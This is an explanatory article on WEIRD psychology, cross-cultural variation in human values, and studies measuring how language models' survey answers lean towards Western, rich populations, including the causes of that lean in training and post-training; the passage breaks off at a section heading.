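# WEIRD psychology, cultural variation in human values, and the choice of values for AI

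## What WEIRD research says about how human values vary

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) often say they aim to align it with "human values". The phrase implies that people in general share a set of values. Psychologists and anthropologists have measured for decades how much values and moral judgments differ between societies. Much of that work now goes under the label WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic), which describes the populations that behavioural scientists have mostly studied.

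An alignment target is what developers mean to align an AI system with, which may be a user's instructions, people's preferences or a set of values. Developers train a language model such as ChatGPT in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. In post-training, developers shape how it answers, often using preference data, which are records of which of several responses people chose. It therefore matters who wrote the text and who chose the responses. When Atari and colleagues compared ChatGPT with survey samples in 2023, they found that it most resembled WEIRD populations, but this resemblance does not establish whom a model ought to serve.

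### The 2010 paper

Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) introduced the label in *The weirdest people in the world?*, a review that began with who takes part in experiments. They cited an analysis of leading journals in six branches of psychology from 2003 to 2007, which found that 68% of subjects came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialized countries. Those countries hold about 12% of the world's population. In the main journal of social psychology, 67% of the American samples consisted solely of undergraduates taking psychology courses. They calculated that an American undergraduate was more than 4,000 times as likely to end up in a study as a randomly chosen person outside the West. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, over 90% of experimental participants still come from the United States, Canada and a few Western European countries.

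Henrich and colleagues argued that narrow sampling is a problem because people differ substantially across societies and the group psychologists study most often is not near the middle of the human range. They compared industrialized with small-scale societies, then Western with non-Western ones, Americans with other Westerners, and finally university-educated Americans with other Americans. At each step, the most studied group was at or near one end of the distribution. They also expected a full count of human similarities to be large, and listed several, including the recognition of basic facial expressions of emotion.

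Henrich and colleagues deliberately left personal values out of their review. Researchers already expected values to vary, and the review covered only domains that most of them had assumed to be universal. It therefore provides only indirect evidence about values, from experiments on fairness, cooperation and moral reasoning.

### Fairness and moral judgment

In the Ultimatum Game, played once, a proposer receives real money and offers a share of it to an anonymous responder. If the responder accepts, each keeps their part; if the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would take any positive offer, and a proposer who knew this would offer the minimum. Subjects in industrialized countries, mostly students, typically offer 40% to 50%, and often refuse offers below about 30%. By the mid-1990s, some researchers took such results as evidence of evolved, universal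 motives.

Two linked projects then ran this game and similar ones in 23 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and subsistence farmers. Henrich and colleagues reported results for 15 societies from the second project. American adults made the highest average offers in the Dictator Game, a version in which the second player cannot refuse. Their offers were nearly double those of the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, and of the Tsimane in the Bolivian Amazon. Americans were also among the most willing to punish. The offer that would earn a proposer the most, given how often people in that society refuse, was five times as high in the American sample as in 70% of the other societies. In almost half of the societies, people became more willing to refuse offers that were too *generous*, which undergraduates do not do.

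Offers rose with a population's involvement in markets and participation in a world religion, and punishment rose with community size. Henrich and colleagues concluded that economists may have been measuring a particular set of norms for dealing with money and strangers.

Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, accepted the complaint about sampling but doubted this kind of evidence. They suggested that players in different places may interpret the situation differently without any deep psychological difference between them. That is a serious problem for claims about underlying motives, but less serious for the claim about norms, since part of having a norm is knowing which situations it covers.

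Studies of moral reasoning show a similar pattern. Lawrence Kohlberg's influential scheme of moral development ranks reasoning from abstract principles of justice and individual rights highest. A meta-analysis covering 27 countries, cited by Henrich and colleagues, found such reasoning in all the Western urban samples and in none of the small-scale societies. Richard Shweder and colleagues questioned the ranking itself. They described this justice-based morality as an "ethic of autonomy" and proposed that two other ethics are common outside the West: one of community, in which duties follow from a person's role, and one of divinity, in which people must not degrade something holy in themselves. On that view, someone who condemns a harmless but impure act is applying a different standard, not reasoning at a lower stage.

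Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale Societies Exhibit Fundamental Variation in the Role of Intentions*, tested whether people judge a deliberate wrong more harshly than an accidental one. They gave people in eight small-scale and two Western societies stories about physical harm, poisoning, theft and broken food taboos. Across all ten societies combined, people judged intentional acts about five times as severely as accidental ones, according to Live Science's *Right or Wrong?*. But people gave intent the most weight in Los Angeles and in Storozhnitsa, in rural Ukraine, and much less among the Hadza, the Himba of southern Africa and the people of Yasawa, an island in Fiji. Barrett and colleagues point out that intent is central to both legal and moral judgment in industrialized societies. They suggest that this may be a fairly recent cultural norm rather than an inherent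 feature of human morality.

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories through a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. The scenarios varied nine factors, such as humans against pets, many lives against few, and pedestrians crossing legally against jaywalkers. The three strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Respondents were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. None of the six personal characteristics that the team recorded, including age, gender and religiosity, reversed any preference.

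Countries differed in how strongly they held these preferences. Among the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, Awad and colleagues found three clusters: a Western one, an Eastern one that includes Japan, Indonesia and Pakistan, and a third labelled "southern", as MIT News reported. The respondents chose to visit the site, so they do not represent their countries, and a hundred volunteers are weak evidence about a nation. A widespread preference also does not determine policy. In 2017, a German ethics commission had already ruled that self-driving cars must not distinguish between people by age, which conflicts with one of the strongest preferences in the data.

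### The dispute over the Müller-Lyer illusion

The most famous example in the WEIRD literature is the Müller-Lyer illusion, which concerns visual perception rather than values. Two lines of equal length seem unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Marshall Segall and colleagues tested the illusion in the 1960s, and Henrich and colleagues reprinted their results for 16 societies. American undergraduates needed one line to be about a fifth longer before the two looked equal, while San foragers of the Kalahari showed no measurable illusion. The usual explanation was that people who grow up around carpentered corners learn to read such angles as depth.

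Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, call the claim that culture produces the Müller-Lyer illusion almost certainly false. Many kinds of animals experience the illusion, and the statistics of natural scenes are enough to explain it. It persists when curves or dots replace the straight lines, and it arises in senses other than sight, even in people blind from birth. Amir and Firestone also found the older cross-cultural data inconsistent. In 1905, for example, the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers reported a *stronger* illusion among two forest peoples of India than among the English.

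A newer study, *Beyond Muller-Lyer*, disputes their wider conclusion. It compares city dwellers in Britain and the United States with people in a Namibian town and in rural Namibian villages, and reports "profound differences in visual processing" across several other illusions. Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart* describes one such result from Namibia. Himba participants focused on the circular parts of a black-and-white pattern called the Coffer illusion, while urban participants picked out the rectangles first. Both sides could be partly right, since one illusion could be innate while others depend on learned habits of seeing. The WEIRD literature may lose its best-known example, but the evidence on fairness and moral judgment does not depend on it.

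### Why WEIRD psychology arose

In 2010, Henrich and colleagues took no position on where the differences come from. In his book *The WEIRDest People in the World* (2020), Joseph Henrich explains them through cultural evolution, in which a population's beliefs, values and practices change as people learn from others and some of what they learn spreads more than the rest. People copy the majority and those with prestige, often without knowing why a practice works. Groups whose norms help them cooperate tend to outcompete their rivals, and their norms spread.

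Henrich applies this to medieval Europe. He argues that the Western Church's rules on marriage and the family, including bans on marrying cousins, broke up the dense kin networks that had organised people's lives. People moved more and had to deal with strangers. Impersonal markets and towns grew, along with institutions that suited them. Over centuries, on this account, people became more individualistic and more trusting of those outside the family, and individual-centred law and Protestantism followed. If Henrich is right, WEIRD values are the product of one unusual history, and other societies are not necessarily moving towards them.

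Schulz, Bahrami-Rad, Beauchamp and Henrich (2019) added country-level data to the argument, including voluntary blood donations as a measure of altruism towards strangers. Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020) reused some of these data in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology* and cited them as showing that WEIRD nations are outliers on creativity, altruism, obedience and corruption. Comparisons between countries can be consistent with a historical account without ruling out competing explanations.

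In a symposium on Henrich's book, the anthropologist Agustín Fuentes objected that a book about how the West became "particularly prosperous" almost ignores slavery and colonialism. He counted the word "slavery" three times and "colonialism" twice in 583 pages. He also suggested that the psychology Henrich describes might have helped to produce colonial rule. Henrich (2022) replied to the symposium in *Cognitive bugs, alternative models, and new data*. He also partly answers the objection in the book, where he argues that whether one dwells on the triumphs or the atrocities of European expansion, one still has to explain why it came out of Europe after 1500. That is a fair defence of his account of where the psychology came from, which concerns earlier centuries, but a much weaker defence of his account of the West's wealth.

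### Measuring the distance between populations

Direct evidence on values comes mostly from the World Values Survey, which repeatedly asks national samples in dozens of countries about their values and beliefs. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed its results into a map with two axes, summarised in *The interplay of migration and cultural similarity between countries*. One axis runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, deference to authority) to secular-rational values, which give these less weight. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values such as equality, environmental protection and a say in decisions.

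A map of this kind places each country at its average. Muthukrishna and colleagues object that averages hide the spread of opinion: a country split into two hostile camps can have the same mean as one where everybody stands in the middle. They borrowed a measure from population genetics, the fixation index, and treated survey questions like locations in the genome and answers like gene variants. For one question and two countries of equal size, it is

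distance = (T − W) / T

where T is the chance that two people drawn from the pooled population give different answers, and W is the same chance for two people from the same country. Suppose that the question allows only yes or no, and that two-thirds of country A and one-third of country B say yes. Half of the pooled population says yes, so T = 2 × ½ × ½ = 0.50. Within either country, W = 2 × ⅔ × ⅓ = 0.44. The distance is (0.50 − 0.44) / 0.50, or about 0.11. The table sets this beside the two extreme cases.

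| Yes in country A | Yes in country B | T | W | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 67% | 33% | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |

The overall cultural distance is the average across all questions. Muthukrishna and colleagues used answers from 170,247 people in 80 countries, collected between 2005 and 2014. They merged answers such as "agree" and "strongly agree", because willingness to pick the extreme option varies between societies for reasons unrelated to belief. The distance from the United States is 0.026 for Canada, 0.046 for Great Britain, 0.115 for Japan, 0.150 for China and 0.234 for Egypt.

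Cultural distance from the United States also predicts many recorded psychological differences, such as those in individualism and extraversion, better than distance from China does. Muthukrishna and colleagues offer two explanations, which may both be true. Americans may be outliers, or Western researchers may have chosen to study the traits on which other people looked odd to them. In the second case, psychologists working from a Chinese perspective would have studied different traits and found different outliers. This possibility should temper any claim that WEIRD people are unusual in every respect.

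The same numbers support three warnings that, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, came with the label. First, dividing societies into WEIRD and non-WEIRD is no more useful than dividing animals into penguins and non-penguins. Zambia (0.083) is closer to the United States than Sweden is (0.115). Second, societies don't fall along a single scale from more to less WEIRD. Sweden and Colombia are about equally far from the United States, yet 0.261 from each other. Third, the acronym contains no theory of why people differ. Researchers often disregard the second warning. *The "WEIRDEST" Organizations in the World?*, for example, treats distance from the United States as a continuous indicator of a country's "WEIRDness".

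### Variation within countries

Cultural distance also roughly measures the share of variation in answers that lies between countries rather than within them. Every distance that Muthukrishna and colleagues measured from the United States or China is below 0.3. The distance between the United States and China is 0.150, so at most about 15% of the variation in answers lies between the two countries, and the rest lies within them. (The figure is an upper limit because the formula for multiple-choice questions divides by the number of groups minus one, which doubles the result for two equal groups.) Fifteen per cent is still a lot by the standards of population genetics. *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* estimates that cultural differences between ethnolinguistic groups are roughly ten times as large as the comparable genetic differences.

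Some large countries also vary more internally than others. The average distance between regions is 0.11 in India, 0.09 across the European Union, 0.05 in China and 0.01 in the United States. Two Indian regions are, on average, about as far apart as the United States and Japan. Americans also differ by social class. Henrich and colleagues note that college-educated Americans reason about morality almost entirely within the ethic of autonomy, while those without a college education also draw on the ethics of community and divinity. A person's country is therefore a weak guide to their values, even when national averages differ widely.

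## How language models' answers compare with those of the world's populations

Researchers usually compare a language model with human populations by giving it survey questions that people have already answered and treating its replies as if they came from one more country. Atari, Xue and colleagues did this in *Which Humans?* (2023) with GPT, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT. They were responding to AI researchers' habit of calling such models "human-like" without specifying which humans.

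The human answers came from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, which ran from mid-2017 to early 2022. After cleaning, Atari and colleagues had data on 262 variables from 94,278 respondents in 65 nations. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so they sampled 1,000 GPT responses per question, about the size of a national sample.

An initial cluster analysis, which grouped populations by the similarity of their answers, placed GPT closest to the United States and Uruguay, and then to a group that included Canada, Great Britain, Australia and Germany. GPT was furthest from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. In comparisons on separate sets of questions, it was especially close to WEIRD populations on political attitudes.

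### The two-stage correlation

The best-known figure in *Which Humans?* comes from two correlations. Atari and colleagues first correlated each nation's average answers with GPT's answers across all the questions. This gave one number per nation, which is high when GPT's answers rise and fall from question to question as that nation's do. They then correlated these numbers with each nation's cultural distance from the United States, which was available for 49 nations.

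The invented example below has four questions, each answered on a scale from 1 to 10.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Correlation with model | Distance from US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 9 | 2 | 7 | 4 | | |
| Country A | 8 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Country B | 5 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Country C | 6 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| Country D | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 | −0.17 | 0.23 |

The first stage produces the correlations with the model. The second stage correlates the last two columns, which gives −0.69. Similarity to the model tends to fall as distance from the United States increases, although country C is an exception.

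With the real data, Atari and colleagues found a correlation of r = −.70 between a country's cultural distance from the United States and its similarity to GPT. Cultural distance accounts for about half of the variation between countries in that similarity (0.70² = 0.49). The result held when they used ranks and when they allowed for similarities between neighbouring countries. Similarity to GPT also rose with a country's score on the United Nations' Human Development Index (r = .85), its income per person (.85) and its share of internet users (.69). Wealth and development therefore correlate with similarity to GPT at least as strongly as cultural closeness to the United States does.

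The abstract of *Which Humans?* describes the figure of −.70 as a measure of performance on "cognitive psychological tasks", but the body of the paper calculates it from the survey answers, so it concerns values and attitudes.

The second correlation uses cultural distances from the United States that were calculated from earlier waves of the World Values Survey, so both of its variables come from largely the same kind of data. Any model that answered roughly as Americans do would produce a similar downward slope. The correlation shows how steadily GPT's resemblance to a population declines with cultural distance from the United States, but it is not independent evidence that GPT is close to Americans.

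### Thinking style and self-description

Atari and colleagues ran two smaller tests that did not use the World Values Survey. In one, the triad task, a participant sees three items, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and picks the two most closely related. Psychologists call it analytic thinking to pair hair with beard, because they belong to the same category, and holistic thinking to pair hair with shampoo, because they are used together. People in WEIRD societies pair by category more often. The team gave GPT a set of 20 triads 1,100 times and compared its choices with those of 31 human populations. GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. Nearly all the human data came from a website, so the national samples may over-represent educated internet users.

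The other test adapts a task in which people complete sentences beginning "I am…". People in WEIRD societies tend to name personal traits ("I am hard-working"), while people elsewhere more often name roles and family ties. GPT mostly listed personal traits. However, the researchers asked GPT how an *average person* might describe themselves, whereas the human participants had described themselves. The result is therefore evidence about how GPT describes a typical human, as Atari and colleagues present it, and not about any self-concept GPT might have. That description is inaccurate, since most people do not live in WEIRD societies.

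### An outlier whose nearest neighbours are WEIRD

*Which Humans?* describes GPT both as an outlier among human populations and as closest to WEIRD ones. Both can be true, because the populations closest to GPT can still be far from it. When Atari and colleagues reduced the survey to its main dimensions of variation, GPT looked Western on the first two but stood apart from every nation on the third and fourth. The correlations cannot show this kind of gap, because a model that scored two points higher than Canadians on every question would still correlate perfectly with them.

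Later work suggests that the gap between models and people is large. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents on ten basic values, such as security, tradition and self-direction. Most of the models were further from their closest country than the two most dissimilar countries were from each other. About 92% of that gap came from a difference in average answers. Saying that a model resembles Americans therefore means only that it resembles them more than it resembles, for example, Ethiopians. Many models also varied less across repeated answers than the people of any country vary among themselves.

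*Which Humans?* tested only one family of models, and Henrich's website still lists it as a 2023 preprint. Other groups have since tested more models. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) scored five and found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the closest to WEIRD populations and BLOOM, which was trained on many languages, was the furthest from them. *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?* (MacAndrew, 2026) reports from an interview with Atari that the *Which Humans?* team repeated its analysis with newer models and with questions in Spanish, and that the results barely changed, but it gives no figures.

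### Map positions and cultural prompting

In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024) placed five GPT models on the Inglehart-Welzel map by asking them the ten survey questions that define it. They prompted each model, all released between 2020 and 2024, to answer as "an average human being" or something equivalent.

All five models were on the self-expression side, near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 map units from Finland and 0.21 from Andorra, but 4.10 from Jordan and 3.95 from Ghana. The models differed more on the axis from traditional to secular-rational values, and newer versions did not move steadily in either direction. The prompt leaves some doubt about whether a model's answers reflect its default values or its guess about the average person. If they are guesses, they are inaccurate,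 because the average person's answers are not close to those of Finns.

Tao and colleagues also tested cultural prompting, in which the prompt tells the model to answer as someone born and living in a named country. With the three later models, this brought the answers closer to the real national average for 71% to 81% of 107 countries and territories. GPT-4o's average distance fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and its distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But the prompt made the match much worse for some countries. GPT-4o's distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43, and its distance from Switzerland rose from 0.45 to 2.48.

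A model can match a population's average answer and still misrepresent its range of opinion. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, asked models to answer as individual World Values Survey respondents from 12 countries, given a short description of each person's age, religion and outlook. The standard deviation of GPT-4o's answers was 58% of that of the real ones. Training a model further on the survey improved its accuracy but narrowed its range. The most accurate model reproduced 70% to 87% of the spread in WEIRD countries but only 11% in Nigeria, where it gave nearly all respondents the same answers. A company that used such a model to test a product or policy on simulated Nigerians would be testing it on something close to a single stereotype.

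### How reliable the measurements are

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) questioned whether surveys can measure a model's cultural leanings. They tested three assumptions behind such surveys on five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The first assumption, stability, is that a model's answers do not depend on trivial features of the test. Khan and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. These changes often shifted answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.114 is the standard deviation between countries in the human data. They also had models judge pairs of job application letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking the models for reasons before the rating significantly changed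 their preferences on three of the six cultural dimensions tested.

Extrapolability is the assumption that a match with a culture on a few issues predicts a match on others. Khan and colleagues tested this by grouping countries by one or two cultural dimensions and comparing the groups with those based on all six. Agreement was close to chance for both human data and the models' answers, which is a reason for caution about short questionnaires in general.

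To test steerability, they prompted models to answer 180 questions as people from 15 countries would. With a standard cultural prompt, the average distance between a model's answers and a human population's was 6.14 times the average distance between two human populations. A prompt optimised on half of the data reduced the ratio to 1.94. With either prompt, a model told to imitate a nation was therefore further from that nation's opinions, on average, than people from another country were. This is compatible with the results of Tao and colleagues, who tested whether cultural prompting improves on a model's default answers, because a prompt can bring a model's answers closer to Jordan's and still leave them further away than another country's.

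Khan and colleagues also re-examined a widely discussed finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently by nationality. The model ranked countries when it had to prefer one country's lives over another's, but it chose "no preference" in every comparison when the scale included that option. Khan and colleagues nevertheless say their results do not make cultural evaluations fundamentally invalid.

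Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, found that how well a model matches human answers also depends on technical settings. When one small model from the French company Mistral reasoned before answering and its answers were sampled at random, it matched average American answers about as well as other Western countries do. When it always produced the most probable next word instead, the match was worse than that between Germany and Iran. Among people, some opinions tend to go together. Those who want a larger role for religion, for instance, may also be more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. Even when the model's average answers matched well, the links between its answers differed from the American pattern far more than those of any two countries in the study differed from each other.

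Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put a number on the problem. They gave the ten map questions to twelve models and calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model on each question:

ratio = (S + P) / M

S is the standard deviation of the model's answers across ten runs of the same prompt. P is the standard deviation across 30 rewordings of the prompt. M is the standard deviation across the models' average answers. When the ratio exceeds 1, the noise in one model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models.

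When GPT-4o rates whether abortion is justifiable on a scale from 1 to 10, S is 1.03, P is 0.98 and M is 1.46. The ratio is (1.03 + 0.98) / 1.46 = 1.38, so this pair of model and question fails. GPT-4o gave the same answer every time on whether homosexuality is justifiable, so its ratio there is 0. Of the 117 valid pairs, 49 (42%) failed.

Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge that adding S and P assumes the worst case, which makes the test strict in this respect. If the two sources of noise are independent, the usual way to combine them is to take the square root of the sum of their squares. That gives 1.42 for GPT-4o on abortion and a ratio of 0.97, which narrowly passes.

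Nguyen and Ahmad call the denominator, M, the "cultural signal", but it measures differences between models, not between countries. If every model gave nearly the same Western answer, M would be close to zero and even slight noise would cause a failure, although the models would clearly lean Western. A high ratio therefore means that researchers cannot reliably tell one model from another, but they may still be able to tell a model's answers from Jordan's.

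Changing only the tone of the instructions moved some models a long way on the map. Nguyen and Ahmad wrote the instructions in neutral, friendly and combative styles, and one Mistral model shifted by up to 2.41 map units, which is more than enough to change which country a model appears closest to. A small version of Qwen, a Chinese model, moved by only 0.11.

The models still leaned Western again. Under neutral instructions, all ten models that answered enough questions to be placed on the map fell in its self-expression half, including four built in China. Their positions on the traditional–secular axis ranged from −1.72 to 3.96. This evidence supports the claim that models generally lean towards self-expression values and the answers of WEIRD countries, but not the claim that a particular model is "closest to Finland". All of it also comes from prompts in English. The other two models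 could not be placed because they declined to answer some questions. Llama 3.1 declined questions on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT, a model designed for Arabic speakers, declined to answer on national pride. Countries differ sharply on such questions, so refusals remove some of the most informative evidence.

### Differences within Europe

National comparisons leave open which people within a country a model resembles. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, addressed this with the European Social Survey, using 50,116 respondents from 29 European countries and Israel. They tested ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4. Each model answered 47 questions on values and opinions 20 times, and the team used its most common answer to each. For every respondent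 and question, they calculated

score = 1 − (gap between the two answers) / (number of answer options)

and averaged the scores. If a person answers 8 on a ten-option question and the model answers 6, the score is 0.8.

The models agreed most with Swedes and least with Bulgarians. The difference was 0.09, or roughly nine-tenths of a step on a ten-option question. They also agreed more with people who were better educated, financially comfortable or not religious. Among religious groups, they agreed most with Protestants and least with Muslims, a difference of 0.05. The pattern was similar across models, whichever country their developers came from. Wightman and colleagues suggest that questions about gender equality and same-sex couples may explain much of the religious gap, since most models either decline to answer these or answer in favour of equal rights.

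The scores are less useful for ranking the models. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average, but it also tended to choose the middle of the scale, which is never very far from anyone's answer.

Differences in education, income and similar characteristics did not explain the gaps between countries, which barely shrank when the team reweighted each national sample to have the same social make-up. Depending on the model, a respondent's country explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in individual scores, at least as much as 15 social characteristics combined. But for most of the models, country explained much less on a narrower set of 21 questions about personal values. Two people in different countries may give the same importance to security or tradition and still disagree about immigration or same-sex couples, so how much a model's resemblance to people varies by country depends partly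 on which of these a researcher counts as values.

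## How the skew enters models and reaches their users

A skew towards WEIRD answers could enter a model through its training text, post-training, or the language a user writes in. It could then pass into what people write with the model's help. The evidence on training text consists of correlations across countries, but there is some causal evidence for the later steps, because researchers could change one thing at a time.

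### Training text

Atari and colleagues suspected that GPT resembles WEIRD populations because those populations dominate its training text. *Whose Values Prevail?* (Qi, Papyshev and colleagues, 2025) sums up this hypothesis as "WEIRD in, WEIRD out", after the programmers' saying "garbage in, garbage out". The hypothesis is plausible, since people without internet access contribute little text and people under censorship may not write what they think. Developers also train mostly on English text, as *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) points out.

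Qi and colleagues tested the hypothesis on GPT-3.5 Instruct, an older OpenAI model, using 47 World Values Survey questions and data from 64 countries and territories. They compared the distribution of the model's answers with that of each population using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far answers have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose a question has four options, half of a population picks the first and half the second, and the model always picks the second. Half of the answers have to move one step, an average of 0.5 steps per answer. Dividing by the largest possible shift, three steps, gives a distance of 0.17.

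Qi and colleagues then scored each country separately on the five parts of the acronym. When the prompt named no country, a higher score on any of the five went with a closer match to the model. But rich countries also tend to be educated and industrialized. When they put all five into one regression, only national income per person (β = −0.47) and being Western (β = −0.32, barely statistically significant) still predicted a closer match. The model also matched East Asian populations and Russia relatively well. It may therefore represent poor populations worse than non-Western ones.

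The national origin of training text is hard to establish, so the team used three stand-ins: a country's number of internet users, the share of its population online, and its internet freedom as rated by Freedom House. The number of users had no significant correlation with the match, which counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis. Internet freedom accounted for part of the link between wealth and the match. The path through internet freedom had a coefficient of −0.15 to −0.20, depending on the prompt, but the direct path from wealth was more than twice as strong.

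Even that partial result is weak evidence about the role of training text. People in countries with a free internet also tend to hold more liberal values, so their values might resemble the model's regardless of how much of its text they wrote. Qi and colleagues add that internet freedom may partly reflect where companies recruit the people who rate responses, so it would also partly measure the effect of post-training.

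If the text is responsible, models built in other countries from similar text should show the same skew, and most of them do. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) ranked 66 countries and regions by how well their survey answers matched those of six models. The United States came first for all six, including the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek, though sometimes by a tiny margin. DeepSeek scored 0.911 for the United States and 0.908 for Chile. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) tested eight models, two of them from DeepSeek, and found that most favoured the United States when the prompt named no culture.

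Other tests have given different results. *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* (Kan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Western models put autonomy first while Chinese ones favour harmony. Two further studies looked for a default nationality by naming a country and measuring what changed. *The Culture Within* (2026) found that naming the United States altered the internal state of three models less than naming any other country, as if it were already their default. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) measured how often a model changed its answer after the user added "I am from" and a country. By that measure, the United States was never the closest culture to any model's default, and for two models it was the furthest. A model that leans towards American survey answers therefore doesn't necessarily treat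 every user as an American. A lean shared by models from different countries also doesn't prove that shared text caused it, since their developers may also use similar post-training methods and data.

### The responses that raters can choose from

In post-training, a model usually writes the responses that people choose between, so preference data can only record preferences among responses the model has already written. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, illustrate the problem with a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, such as "May the love and support of your faith bring you strength", while others would want a secular one, such as a reminder that healing takes time.

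If the model writes four secular replies, a religious rater has to choose among them and might pick the warmest. The data then record a preference for warmth but not the rater's wish for a mention of faith. Recruiting more religious raters would not help, because they would see the same four replies.

To measure how narrow the choice is, the team compared people and models on the same 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of the prompts, each with four responses: a balanced one, two from opposite ends of a value dimension, and the default answer of Meta's Llama model. About 70% of the prompts concerned the two axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map. On these axes, a secular-rational or self-expressive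 choice scored 1, a balanced one 0.5, and a traditional or survival-focused one 0. A person's position on each axis was the average of these scores, excluding choices of the default answer.

In all five countries people clustered around the balanced position, but substantial numbers fell in each of the map's four quadrants. Some of this spread must be chance, since each position is based on only about seven choices. Then 21 models answered the same prompts in their own words, and GPT-4o scored the answers. The English answers of all 21 models fell almost entirely in the quadrant of secular-rational and self-expression values.

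The models' English responses matched 41% of human preferences. To calculate this, Zhang and colleagues took the lowest model score on each axis and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The other 59% leaned further towards traditional values, survival values or both than any of the models did. This does not mean that people disliked 59% of the responses.

### Negatively correlated sampling

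Developers usually draw the candidate responses independently of one another. When Zhang and colleagues drew four responses in this way, only 15% of the sets, on average, contained one that expressed traditional values. If p is the chance that a single response does so, the chance of at least one in four is

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)⁴

If p is the same for every prompt and model, 15% coverage corresponds to a p of about 4%. A developer would then have to show raters more than 20 responses to reach 60% coverage. Making the models' choice of words more random did not reliably increase coverage.

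Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called negatively correlated sampling, in which having one kind of response in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. They achieved it by telling one model to write four responses at once "that represent diverse values". The instruction named no particular values, yet coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60% and of survival values from 30% to 53%, so the models could evidently already write such responses.

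The team also tested whether this changes what a model can learn. They took prompts from PRISM, an existing preference dataset, and had GPT-4o pick the candidate response that best fitted a given value, such as traditional values. Then they trained Llama models on these choices and compared them with the originals. After training on independently drawn candidates, even from 21 different models, the new model expressed the value better than the original only about half the time, no better than chance. After training on negatively correlated candidates from a single model, it did so 70% to 90% of the time.

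Since the prompts and the judge stayed the same, this is good causal evidence that narrow candidates can prevent a model from learning other values. It doesn't show how the candidates became narrow, and a model rather than people made the choices in this test. To collect choices from people, Zhang and colleagues used the new method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

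### Before and after post-training

Researchers can look for the origin of a skew by testing the same model before and after post-training. Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) did this in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* with questions such as "What traditional dances exist?", which leave the model to pick a place. The full set has 1,320 questions in each of 24 languages, but they compared training stages only in English.

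Normalised entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its mentions across countries. It is 1 when every country gets an equal share and 0 when one country gets them all. For OLMo-2-7B, an open model whose developers publish its intermediate stages, entropy fell from 0.84 after pretraining to 0.63 after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and was 0.64 in the final version. The final model named more countries than before (158 against 102), but its mentions were more concentrated, especially on the United States and Japan. Entropy fell in nearly all of the models tested, though not in one version of Google's Gemma.

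A model can mention a country without sharing its people's values. One that picks Japan when asked about dances may still answer questions about religion or family differently from Japanese people. Luther and Brown found that models had trouble matching Japan even when told to.

*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) made a similar comparison for seven model families, measuring how favourably they treat different countries. In Qwen, the spread between countries grew from 3.9 to 30.3 percentage points after post-training. Post-training made models from all three Western developers less favourable to China, and models from three of the four Chinese developers more favourable. But neither study used survey questions about values, so they don't establish how much of the WEIRD skew arises during post-training.

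### The language of the question

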